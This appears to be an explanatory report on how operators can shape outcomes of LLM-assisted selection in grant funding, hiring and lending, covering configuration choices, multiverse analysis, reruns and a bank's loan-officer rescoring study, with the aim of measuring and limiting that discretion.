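# Operator influence on automated selection: measuring and limiting human discretion in AI-assisted decisions

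## Where people act in an automated selection

Automated selection is the use of software to choose people or items from a larger set, such as applicants to interview, loans to approve or research proposals to fund. Organisations have long done this with search filters and scoring formulas. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also do selection work that used to need a human reader, because they can process a whole application and return a score. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how the funder La Caixa already uses them to find proposals with little chance of success, with a quick human review as a safeguard. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding, plans to test an AI on past applications and compare its results with the decisions people made.

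People shape the outcome of an automated selection even when nobody reads the applications. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up, runs or can alter the selection system. The *pipeline* is every step from assembling the candidates to announcing the winners, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The *candidate pool* is the set that the system chooses from. The *recorded rules* are the written procedure and settings that the organisation says it used to make the selection. *Discretion* is any choice that those rules leave to the operator and that can change who or what wins.

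### How a language model scores an application

The operator sends the model a prompt containing the applicant's text and an instruction that sets out the criteria and the scale. The model generates its answer one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An application can therefore score 74 on one run and 78 on the next with nothing changed. Sampling settings make the draw more or less random. The operator can average several scores to get a steadier number, then rank the applications and fund those above a cut-off. A *configuration* is one complete choice of model, prompt, sampling settings, scoring scale and cut-off.

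Thelwall and colleagues had six language models score 2,267 real applications to two UK research councils. They built a short and a long prompt from the councils' published criteria, worded the request five ways for each, and averaged up to ten scores per application. If a model answers 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the proposal is slightly better than a 4. The best model had a rank correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was close to the reviewers' correlation with each other, which was only 0.24. Because reviewers agree so little, there is no agreed correct list of winners to compare with a suspicious one.

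The model's scores also bunched together. In one call with 524 applications, the standard deviation on a six-point scale was 0.82 for the reviewers' scores and 0.29 for the best model's averaged scores. Bunching matters for discretion because it puts many applications close to the cut-off, where small choices decide who wins.

### One thousand applications, fifty grants

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and has money for 50 grants. Its only recorded rule is that an AI model will score every eligible application from 0 to 100, and the 50 with the highest scores will receive grants. An operator who follows this rule exactly can still change which applications receive grants at any of the points below.

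| Point in the pipeline | What the operator can still decide |
|---|---|
| Opening the call | Where to advertise, how long to keep the call open, whom to encourage to apply |
| Eligibility | How strictly to read the word "eligible", whether to accept a late or incomplete file |
| Preparing the text | Which sections the model receives, how to convert a PDF, where to cut a long application |
| Model | Which model to use, and which version of it |
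| Prompt | How to word the criteria, how much weight to give each |
| Sampling and averaging | How random to make the answers, how many scores to collect, how to combine them |
| Scale and ties | Whether to score in whole numbers or decimals, how to order applications with equal scores |
| Faults | What counts as a failed run, and whether to run the system again |
| Checks after scoring | Whose eligibility, conflicts of interest or other funding to look into, and so whom to strike out |
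| Vacant places | Who moves up when a winner withdraws |
| Announcement | Whether to accept the list at all, or to cancel the call and reopen it |

The table omits two common kinds of influence because this rule excludes them. The first is choosing the cut-off. Here the number of grants fixes it at 50th place, but a funder that promises to support "all proposals of sufficient quality" can set it anywhere. The second is an override, in which a person replaces one winner with another, which many funders' rules permit.

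If the recorded rules include no method for breaking ties, the operator can have wide discretion over who is selected. Suppose there are 50 grants, 41 applications score 82 or more, and another 20 score exactly 81. The operator can distribute the remaining nine grants among those 20 applicants in 167,960 ways, all of which comply with the recorded rules.

The number of possible lists exaggerates what is at stake, however, since most of them differ by only a few names. *Operator influence* is the difference between the actual selection and the selections that the operator's other permitted choices would have produced. One simple way to measure it is to count the applications in S(c), the 50 winners under choice c, that are not in S(d), the winners under another permitted choice d. If a different wording of the prompt would have brought in 12 other applications, the choice of wording decided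 12 grants. In the tie, this count can never exceed nine, even though there are 167,960 possible lists.

### What a real call leaves open

Real rules are longer than one sentence, but they can still leave gaps for people to fill. In June 2026 CRANE, a UK network for cyber security research, published a nine-page call for pilot projects worth up to about £580,000 in total. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment" of proposals, but did not specify a model, prompt or cut-off. An award panel would rank the applications by quality, consider the balance of topics, and perhaps resolve ties in favour of early-career researchers. CRANE also kept "discretion over final funding decisions" and could leave money unspent.

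An AI tool then rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). By early October, after a backlash from academics, CRANE had promised to reassess all the applications, Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

It is hard to say whether the triage broke the rules. "Initial assessment" can be stretched to cover rejection. But CRANE had assured applicants that panel members would make the final ranking decisions, and an applicant could fairly have taken this to mean that a person would see every proposal. The assurance can still be literally true of the half of proposals that passed the triage. The call document did not disclose the cutoff at one half.

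Some funders limit reviewers' discretion over how they use AI. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), bar reviewers from asking an AI system for any assessment of a proposal's merit. Reviewers also may not have it summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, even if the model runs on their own computer and discloses nothing. They may use AI to polish the language of a review. These rules are much stricter than CRANE's wording, but their effectiveness depends on the funder knowing what reviewers do when they work alone. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to keep better records of AI use by the outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funds.

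### The Barcelona Activa audit

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an end-to-end audit of that service, which is rare for a working system. The data cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The automated part is TalentClue, a commercial platform that searches and ranks candidate profiles. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to its matching and ranking method.

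A vacancy goes through seven stages:

1. An employer submits it, with the requirements, working conditions and salary.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst, who handles it alone up to the shortlist.
3. The analyst translates the employer's wishes into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst goes through those profiles by hand and draws up the shortlist.
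7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides.

The agency does not record the keywords or filters used for any vacancy, or the make-up of the group that the search left out. Analysts do not record why they include one person and drop another, and they have no formal protocol for doing so. After the shortlist goes to the employer, the agency does not systematically find out what happens.

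Without the keywords, nobody can repeat a search to check whether a second analyst, or the same analyst using a synonym, would have found different people. The lack of filter records is worse, because TalentClue offers sex and age as filters. The agency's records would not show whether an analyst had used them to exclude everyone over 50, so analysts who never used them have no way to prove it.

Measuring operator influence requires comparing the selection made with the selections that were possible. In Barcelona the record of excluded candidates is missing, so nobody can make that comparison or check whether the profiles returned were typical of the people who qualified. The reasons are missing too, so nobody can tell whether an analyst passed over a candidate for lack of a driving licence or out of dislike for the candidate's surname.

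Galdón-Clavell found practically no candidates aged 55 or over anywhere in the pipeline, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. They may never have registered, analysts' searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have cut off the age range while cleaning the data. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the surviving records are not enough to determine which is right.

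For every disparity the audit found, Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform's filtering and the analysts' discretion. Better logs of the analysts' work, which the audit recommends, would help a good deal but would not be enough on their own, because the data also lack candidates' qualifications, skills and experience.

### Steering, accident and pattern

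None of these figures shows that an analyst in Barcelona set out to favour anyone. Deliberate steering means making a permitted choice because of whom it will select. Influence is unintended when the choice changes the selection but the operator made it for another reason, or without thinking about it.

Thelwall and colleagues made a choice that illustrates how people can influence a selection without ill will. Research councils sometimes add a notice to a call saying they particularly welcome a topic, such as AI for social science. The researchers left these notices out of their prompts because they did not know whether reviewers were aware of them or how much weight reviewers would give them. This is sensible in a study, but in a live call the same omission might well deprive some applicants on the welcome topic of grants.

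Suppose the operator in the 1,000-application example deletes the same notice from the prompt after seeing that a friend's proposal has come 53rd. The prompt is now identical to the one an innocent operator would have used, and if the model gives the same scores, the list of winners is identical too. Operator influence, measured by the names that change, is equal in both cases, and only the operator's knowledge and purpose differ. An investigator will therefore learn more from the order of events than from the prompt, especially from whether anyone had seen scores before settling the wording.

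Someone who wants a particular person to win can also bring that about without much effect on the overall statistics. Replacing the 50th application with the 51st changes the outcome for two applicants, but it hardly moves the winners' average score or each university's success rate.

A skewed pattern may be impossible to trace to any one case, and totals that look fair can hide it. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring figure deserves some caution because the agency learns little from employers. But in the middle salary band, €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women's entries reached a shortlist, compared with 9.45% of men's. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, while in part-time work women did slightly better than men. If women's entries in the middle salary band had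 succeeded at the men's rate, about 20 more in every 1,000 would have reached a shortlist, though nobody can identify which ones. The gap alone does not establish operator influence, since some of it may come from differences in experience that the data do not include.

### Three claims about a result

A funder that wants to reassure the 950 rejected applicants might tell them any of the following:

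- The published rules produced this result.
- No person changed the result.
- No person could have changed the result.

People often treat these as the same statement. They differ in meaning, and each can be true while another is false.

Checking that the published rules produced the result requires the inputs and rules precise enough to yield a single list. With 20 applications tied for nine places and no tie-break, the funder can truthfully say only that its list is one of those the rules permit. Showing that the rules were followed also doesn't rule out human intervention. If CRANE's panel had moved a proposal up to balance topics, a person would have changed the result while following the published procedure.

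Proving that no person changed the result would require an account of everything people did between the model's first output and the announcement, including any runs they looked at and discarded. Even if true, the claim doesn't cover choices made before the first output. The operator may have already decided a dozen grants by choosing the model and writing the prompt.

The claim that no person could have changed the result is stronger than the claim that nobody did, because it concerns what people were able to do. An operator who had the password to the table of scores but never used it can truthfully say that nobody interfered, but cannot say that nobody was able to. Even the stronger claim does not guarantee that the system followed the rules. Software could lock everyone out but, through a programming error, pass only the first page of each application to the model, making the result wrong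 under the funder's own procedure.

The claim about powers also needs a specific time. Someone assembled the pool, picked the model and wrote the prompt, so people could always have changed the outcome at some stage. A funder can say at most that nobody could change it after a given moment, such as noon on the closing day. Even then, an operator who had the applications the evening before could have spent it trying out prompts on them.

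## Choosing the pool, the model, the prompt and the cut-off

An operator can learn in an evening which wording favours which applicants by trying out prompts on the real applications. How useful this is depends on how much the winners change from one wording or model to the next. The largest measurement of such variation comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label thousands of texts and then run statistical tests on the labels.

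*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by how a researcher configured the model. The name echoes p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

### Risk and feasibility

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A model labels every sentence, and a statistical test compares the two parties. Call the set of reasonable configurations Φ and any one of them φ. Each φ leads to a conclusion θ(φ), which may or may not match the correct conclusion θ*. Baumann and colleagues define two quantities:

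- *Risk* is the probability that θ(φ) differs from θ* when someone picks φ at random from Φ. It fits an honest researcher who has no strong reason to prefer one reasonable configuration to another.
- *Feasibility* concerns one particular wrong conclusion. That conclusion is feasible if at least one φ in Φ produces it. This fits a researcher who knows what they want to find and is willing to search.

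If one configuration in 100 gives the wrong answer, the risk is only 1%, but the wrong answer is feasible.

To measure both, Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and ran 18 models on them, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. They set the models' sampling randomness to zero, so the differences came from the model and the prompt.

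The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Feasibility was far higher. At least one configuration produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For hypotheses with a real effect, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

These feasibility figures include some very small models that few researchers would defend using. With only the seven best models, the rates fall to 69.7% for inventing an effect and 68.1% for hiding one. Errors were most common where the evidence was borderline. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the models produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time. In a grant competition, the nearest equivalent is the applications ranked around 50th.

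### Why prompt style explains so little

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether its instructions were detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. It seems odd that prompts matter so little when trying a few paraphrases across the models can produce almost any result.

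The regression tests whether one style of prompt leads to wrong conclusions more often than another across thousands of hypotheses. An operator who wants a particular result on one hypothesis needs only one prompt that errs in that direction. If two wordings each lead to a wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses, the regression would find no difference between them. But if those two sets of 30 don't overlap, someone who picks the wording after seeing the results can get a wrong conclusion on 60 of the 100.

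The whole regression explained only 15.4% of the variation in errors, and prompt style accounted for a tiny share of that. The regression could not predict most of what made a particular configuration fail on a particular hypothesis, but an operator can find those failures by trying different configurations. But the high feasibility figures come from varying models and prompts together, so they don't show that paraphrasing alone gives the same freedom to someone who has to use one good model.

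### Tests on newer models

The most capable model in that study was GPT-4o, which is now old. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports the closest test on recent models. It tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, using 11 configurations, on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. One task was to spot AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. The other was to say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, using pairs in which the later day was lower about half the time.

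Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. By this standard, 23 combinations of model and configuration were hacked on the reviews and 44 on the diets. The standard is very lenient, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. The researchers calculated that an ordinary significance test would require 59%, which only two of the diet results reached. Both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which failed to give a valid answer for some of the pairs. On the reviews, none of the five newest models reached 3% under any configuration.

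Recent models look harder to push into a false finding, at least on these two tasks and with a fairly short search. Their results still differ a good deal when the task calls for judgement. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three frontier models used the same rubric to rate how exposed different occupations are to AI, and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimated effect of AI on local labour markets ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on the model. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models re-scored the essays from a published education experiment, and the estimated benefit of the teaching method ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. Scoring a research proposal is more like rating occupations or essays than comparing calories.

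### Multiverse analysis

Baumann and colleagues could count errors because they had human labels to compare with. A funder has no agreed list of correct winners, but it can still find out which of its winners depend on its own choices. Multiverse analysis is a way to do this. Social scientists use it to report a result under every reasonable version of an analysis instead of just one. Applied to a selection, it has three steps:

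1. List the defensible configurations before seeing who wins under any of them.
2. Run them all on the same applications. Average several scores per application within each configuration, so that chance differences between runs do not pass for effects of the wording.
3. Sort the applications into those that win under every configuration, those that win under none, and those whose result depends on the configuration.

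Suppose the funder with 1,000 applications and 50 grants considers three models, four prompt wordings, and two ways of preparing the text (the whole application, or only the summary and research plan). That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations. With five scores per application in each configuration, the funder needs 120,000 scores. The results below are invented.

| Result across the 24 configurations | Applications (invented) |
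|---|---|
| Wins under all 24 | 18 |
| Wins under 13 to 23 | 21 |
| Wins under 1 to 12 | 96 |
| Wins under none | 865 |

Eighteen grants go to the same applications whatever the funder chooses. The other 32 go to some of the 117 applications in the two middle rows, and the configuration determines which ones. The 865 applications in the bottom row would not have received a grant under any choice on the list.

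Risk and feasibility both have counterparts in the choice of configuration. Suppose one application wins under three of the 24 configurations. An operator who picked a configuration at random would have a 3/24, or 12.5%, chance of funding it. One who wanted to fund it could pick any of those three.

To isolate the effect of one choice, the funder has to compare configurations that differ only in that choice. The table's figure of 32 replaced winners is therefore not the effect of rewording the prompt alone. Suppose changing only the model replaces 17 of the 50 winners on average, changing only the wording replaces nine, and changing only the text replaces four. The choice of model would then need the best justification.

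Published multiverse analyses show how much a single result can depend on the analyst's choices. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated one earlier study's analysis in 3,072 ways. Only six, or 0.2%, matched the original on all four outcomes. About a third supported at least one claim opposite to the original. In another third, at least one of the statistical models could not produce an estimate, so choices that are reasonable individually may not work together.

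### How much real selections change

Studies of actual selection tasks suggest that different models' scores differ much more in how high they are than in how they rank the candidates. A fixed cut-off score, such as "fund everything above 80", is therefore riskier than a fixed number of places.

The clearest evidence comes from peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty current models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, and counted a score of 3 or 4 on the review form's 1-to-4 scale as a vote to accept. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, voted to accept 10% of them. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went from reject to accept. An older Gemini model voted to accept 68% of 60 papers, and a newer one voted to accept 15%.

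Guo also told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across all of Guo's changes to the prompt and the software around it, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 percentage points, so the model version affected the acceptance rate more than these changes did.

The gap shrinks when the number of places is fixed. When each model selected its own top 30%, the two Opus versions agreed on about 12.3 of 17 papers and the two Gemini models on 13 of 18, so about 28% of the places went to different papers. At that rate, 14 of the funder's 50 grants would go to different applications, but the funder selects only 5% of applications, and the proportion may be different at that stricter cut-off.

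Job screening has a similar problem with cut-offs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They asked each model for a score out of 100 and, separately, for a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist. They then found the score that best separated the résumés each model would shortlist from those it would not. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that sets a fixed cut-off of 70 is therefore applying a different standard depending on which model it uses.

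The operator also chooses whether to ask the model for a score or a decision, and that choice can change the outcome. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time it gave a yes-or-no answer. With a cut-off of 65, the weaker résumé would be rejected on its average score but shortlisted on the yes-or-no question. The order of the résumés also affected the result. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two picked it less than half the time if it came first.

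In grant scoring, changing the length of the prompt can have the same effect as changing the standard. Thelwall and colleagues found that their best model gave higher average scores with the long prompt than with the short one in all four funding calls. In one call, the averages were 4.82 and 4.41 on a six-point scale. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of those proposals would pass a cut-off of 4.7 with the long prompt, and just over a quarter would pass with the short one. On UK research council panels, members rank the proposals without knowing where the funding line will fall, which is a useful safeguard.

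Operators of automated interviews also choose how to turn an assessment into a decision. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) compared several methods on the same 216 synthetic interview answers. One method scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria, then advanced the candidate if the average was at least 3, rejected the candidate if it was 1.5 or below, and deferred the decision in between. It produced a firm decision, either to advance or to reject, for 71.30% of answers. Another method, which asked whether the answer contained evidence for or against each skill, produced a firm decision for 92.59%, or 46 more answers.

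Some evidence suggests more stability across models. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that nine models ranked job candidates in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. However, these candidates were easy to tell apart because the researchers had made half of each group a clearly better match for the job, whereas candidates near a cut-off tend to be much more alike. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models gave differing final judgements on 39% of résumés.

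The evidence on prompts is also mixed. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tried three versions of its prompts and got similar results overall, though different candidates can win even when the totals are similar. Changes to a prompt seem to matter most when they alter the standard as well as the wording. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that ratings changed drastically under instructions such as "review like the harshest member of a programme committee". In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI systems analysed the same data under different instructions. Mild framing shifted their conclusions a little, while open or repeated encouragement shifted them substantially.

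Even the way files are prepared can decide a case. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the wording, layout and text-extraction quality of resumes while keeping each candidate's qualifications the same. This reversed 29.6% of one model's choices between two candidates and 41.4% of another's. Both models were small and old by current standards, so the rates for the best models may well be lower.

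### Who decides which configurations are sensible

A funder could object, with some justification, that most of this variation comes from configurations no competent person would use. Baumann and colleagues had already left out clearly unreasonable configurations and taken their models and prompts from earlier research where they could, but the feasibility of a false positive still fell from 94.4% to 69.7% when they kept only the best models. Someone has to decide which configurations to allow, though, and if that person is the operator, the discretion has only moved to that decision.

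The obvious way to test whether a configuration is sensible is to compare its decisions with human ones, and this can settle some questions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, which is a decent reason to choose the shorter scale. The test is much weaker in grant review, because the reviewers hardly agree with each other.

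Matching an overall rate is weaker still. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) asked small models to find hate speech in a set of tweets, 43% of which were hateful. One model labelled exactly 43% as hateful but missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. A funder that chose a model because it reproduced last year's success rate could similarly end up with one that rejects strong applications and selects weak ones.

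Sometimes both options are defensible. Guo found that, after a rewrite into neutral language, the stricter Opus version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the more lenient version's listed 12. A third model checked these against the papers and found support for 83% and 87% of them, respectively. The stricter version was mostly pointing out real faults, but a conference can't determine from those figures how many faults should lead to rejection. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that models predicted expert rankings almost as well from a title and abstract as from the full proposal. On that evidence, even a funder that sends the model only the abstract can defend its choice, though applicants might reasonably be angry. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse study of social science methods, concludes that it is hard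 to justify in advance which model to prefer, partly because new ones appear faster than anyone can validate them.

Whoever writes the list can also use it to make a result look solid or arbitrary. Adding a configuration can shrink the groups that always win or never win, but it can't enlarge them. An operator who wants the result to look solid can list 24 near-identical paraphrases for a single model, and a disappointed applicant can add an absurd prompt to make the result look arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues consider this kind of robustness check an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking for the related reason that someone has to choose the checks.

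A multiverse analysis is therefore most convincing when someone with no stake in the winners writes the list of configurations before any scores exist. Anyone who later removes a configuration should be able to give a reason that doesn't mention who wins under it, such as that it failed to return a score for one application in ten. These failures should be reported too. *Making Uncertainty Visible* describes a model that failed completely in 36 cases, and notes that published studies rarely mention such failures.

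If people still disagree about which configurations are sensible, the funder can publish results for both a narrow list and a broad one. The disagreement matters little for an application that wins under every configuration on both lists, but if an application does so only on the narrow list, whether it gets the grant depends on which list is used.

### Controlling the pool

The discussion so far has treated the pool of candidates as fixed. An operator who controls the pool can decide the outcome without changing the model, the prompt or the cut-off, while every score remains correct.

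Suppose there are 50 grants and an application from the operator's friend ranks 53rd. The operator rechecks the files ranked above it and finds three with a missing signature or a late attachment. The rules allow the operator to reject incomplete applications, so the operator removes those three and the friend's application moves up to 50th. An auditor who re-scored the remaining applications would find nothing wrong. In general, an application ranked r, below 50th place, wins a grant once r − 50 of those above it are removed.

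The operator can also change who wins by adding people to the pool. Extending the deadline by a week, or encouraging a few strong researchers to apply, can push out applicants who were just above the cut-off. This may be entirely proper, and a larger pool is often better, but an operator who has already seen some scores knows which applicants this is likely to hurt.

An eligibility rule can change the pool's quality even if quality is not one of its criteria. Guo could include only papers that also had a public preprint, which was true of 29% of the submissions checked. In the search for the random sample, papers with a preprint had an average first rating of 2.19 from human reviewers, compared with 2.01 for the rest. A conference that required a preprint would therefore be selecting for higher ratings.

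In a process with several stages, each stage chooses the pool for the next. The UK research councils that Thelwall and colleagues studied send each proposal to individual reviewers, and only those with good enough average scores go on to a panel. The panel members agreed with each other more than the reviewers did (correlations of 0.38 and 0.24). So the less consistent group decides which proposals the panel sees, and even a panel that ranked those perfectly could not fund one the reviewers had removed.

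Software often makes this first cut. Pagan and colleagues chose 50 candidates per job by ranking CVs on how closely their text resembled the job description. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an employer who did the same could exclude a good candidate who described the same work in different words, and would never learn how its careful AI evaluator might have scored them.

A multiverse analysis can cover some of these choices if they are on the list of choices to vary. The funder can run the same configuration with a strict and a lenient reading of "eligible", or with and without the late applications, and count how many winners change. To do this, it has to keep and score the files it rejected, which the Barcelona employment service could not have done. No rerun can include people who never heard about the call, so to estimate how many are missing, the funder would have to compare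 its applicants with an outside count of the people who could have applied.

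## Running the system again and keeping the preferred result

An operator can leave the pool, the model, the prompt and the cut-off unchanged and still change who wins by running the system again. A *rerun* is a further run on the same case, after which the operator may keep either result. In the example of 1,000 applications and 50 grants, the recorded rule requires an AI model to score every application but does not specify how many times. An operator who cannot edit the list of winners can still look at it and run the scoring again if a friend is missing.

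### The chance of a favourable run

Suppose an applicant wins a grant in a proportion p of runs, and so misses out in any one run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the applicant misses out in all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of winning at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an applicant wins in 30% of runs, an operator who runs the system five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of seeing that applicant win at least once.

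| Share of runs the applicant wins | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

Reruns work equally well for keeping someone out. An applicant who wins in 70% of runs has an 83% chance of losing at least one of five. Getting two results in the same run is harder. Suppose the operator wants a friend who wins in 30% of runs to win and a rival who wins in 70% of runs to lose. If the two results are independent, both occur in only 9% of runs, and the operator has a 38% chance of getting at least one such run in five.

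In the formula, p is one applicant's chance of winning in a single run, not the success rate of the call. The funder supports 5% of applications, but p may be 0 for a very weak application and 1 for a very strong one, in which case rerunning the model would not change the result. Reruns mainly help or hurt applicants near the cut-off.

Averaging several scores in each run makes reruns less useful to an operator seeking a different result. Suppose an applicant's individual scores follow a bell curve and 30% of them clear a fixed cut-off. If each run uses the average of ten scores, the applicant clears the cut-off in about 5% of runs, and the chance of clearing it at least once in five runs falls from 83% to 22%.

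Correlation between runs also lowers the chance of getting at least one win. Suppose the applicant wins in 50% of runs under one version of the model and 10% under another, and the operator is equally likely to have either version. The average is still 30%, but five runs on that version produce at least one win only 69% of the time, averaged over the two possibilities. If the model gives the same output every time, the operator gains nothing by repeating the run.

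Editing the input between runs can raise the chance of getting the preferred result at least once, because the operator sees each result before making the next edit. If run i gives the preferred result with probability pᵢ, the chance of getting it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). If the probabilities are 30%, 50% and 70% in three successive runs, the total chance is about 90%, compared with 66% for three runs at 30%.

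### A bank that allowed no overrides

Rerunning a scoring formula with no randomness is useful only to someone who can edit the inputs, as loan officers at a major European bank could. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied all 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

The officer entered the customer's details, and the bank's software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined a credit bureau's score, personal data such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. The software rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could not override a rejection or add a comment in the customer's favour, but could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

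Officers had a financial incentive to do so. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one step, so officers gained far more from getting a customer past the cut-off than from any other improvement.

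The officers ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. At least half of the applications had only one trial, while one had 69. The number jumped at the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009, the jump moved with it:

| Rating on the first trial | Average trials with the cut-off at 14 | Average trials with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
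| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

A customer rated 12 passed in December but failed in January, after the bank tightened the cut-off because of the financial crisis. If such customers had more complicated paperwork, officers should have needed extra trials for them in both months. The crisis could have changed officers' behaviour in other ways, but the number of trials hardly changed for customers rated 1 to 10. After controlling for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found that failing the first trial was associated with roughly 30% more trials.

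About 16% of the loan applications that failed their first trial had passed by their last. For the rest, officers either did not try to rescue the loan or tried and failed.

One of them was an application for EUR 4,000 on the afternoon of 4 May 2009:

| Time | Debts entered (EUR) | Monthly income entered (EUR) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 23,000 | 1,900 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
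| 4:14:28 | 23,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15:00 | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Rejection by the officer |
| 4:15:31 | 19,000 | 1,950 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16:23 | 10,000 | 1,950 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The officer found that debts of EUR 10,000 would pass, withdrew that version and entered 19,000 instead. When 19,000 failed, the officer went back to 10,000. The final figure is hard to see as a corrected typing error, since the officer had replaced that same figure less than 90 seconds earlier.

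The bank's official systems kept only the last trial and deleted the others. For this loan, they showed a customer with debts of EUR 10,000, a rating of 11 and an acceptance that followed the rules. The full sequence survived because a single risk-management system archived every trial. Loan officers generally did not know about the archive, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

### Corrections and manipulation

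Some reruns correct mistakes, such as when an officer mistypes a salary or forgets a savings account. Even customers with the best possible rating, whose loans were in no danger of rejection, averaged about 1.5 trials, so a second trial is weak evidence of anything improper.

The direction of the edits is more informative. Ratings for applications that failed the first trial improved by about 0.6 of a step by the last, while ratings for those that passed hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the financial score, which officers could influence most easily. However, honest corrections would also tend to help applications that had failed, because an error that makes a customer look worse is more likely to cause a rejection, and officers have more reason to recheck a rejected application.

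Default rates provide a better test of whether the edits made customers' files more accurate. If they did, loans with the same rating should be about equally likely to default, however many trials they took. At the bank, loans accepted at the cut-off rating defaulted more often if they had taken more than two trials. When the cut-off was 14, 12.15% of these loans defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two trials. When the cut-off was 11, the rates were 10.11% and 7.83%. Berg and colleagues found no significant difference at ratings away from the cut-off.

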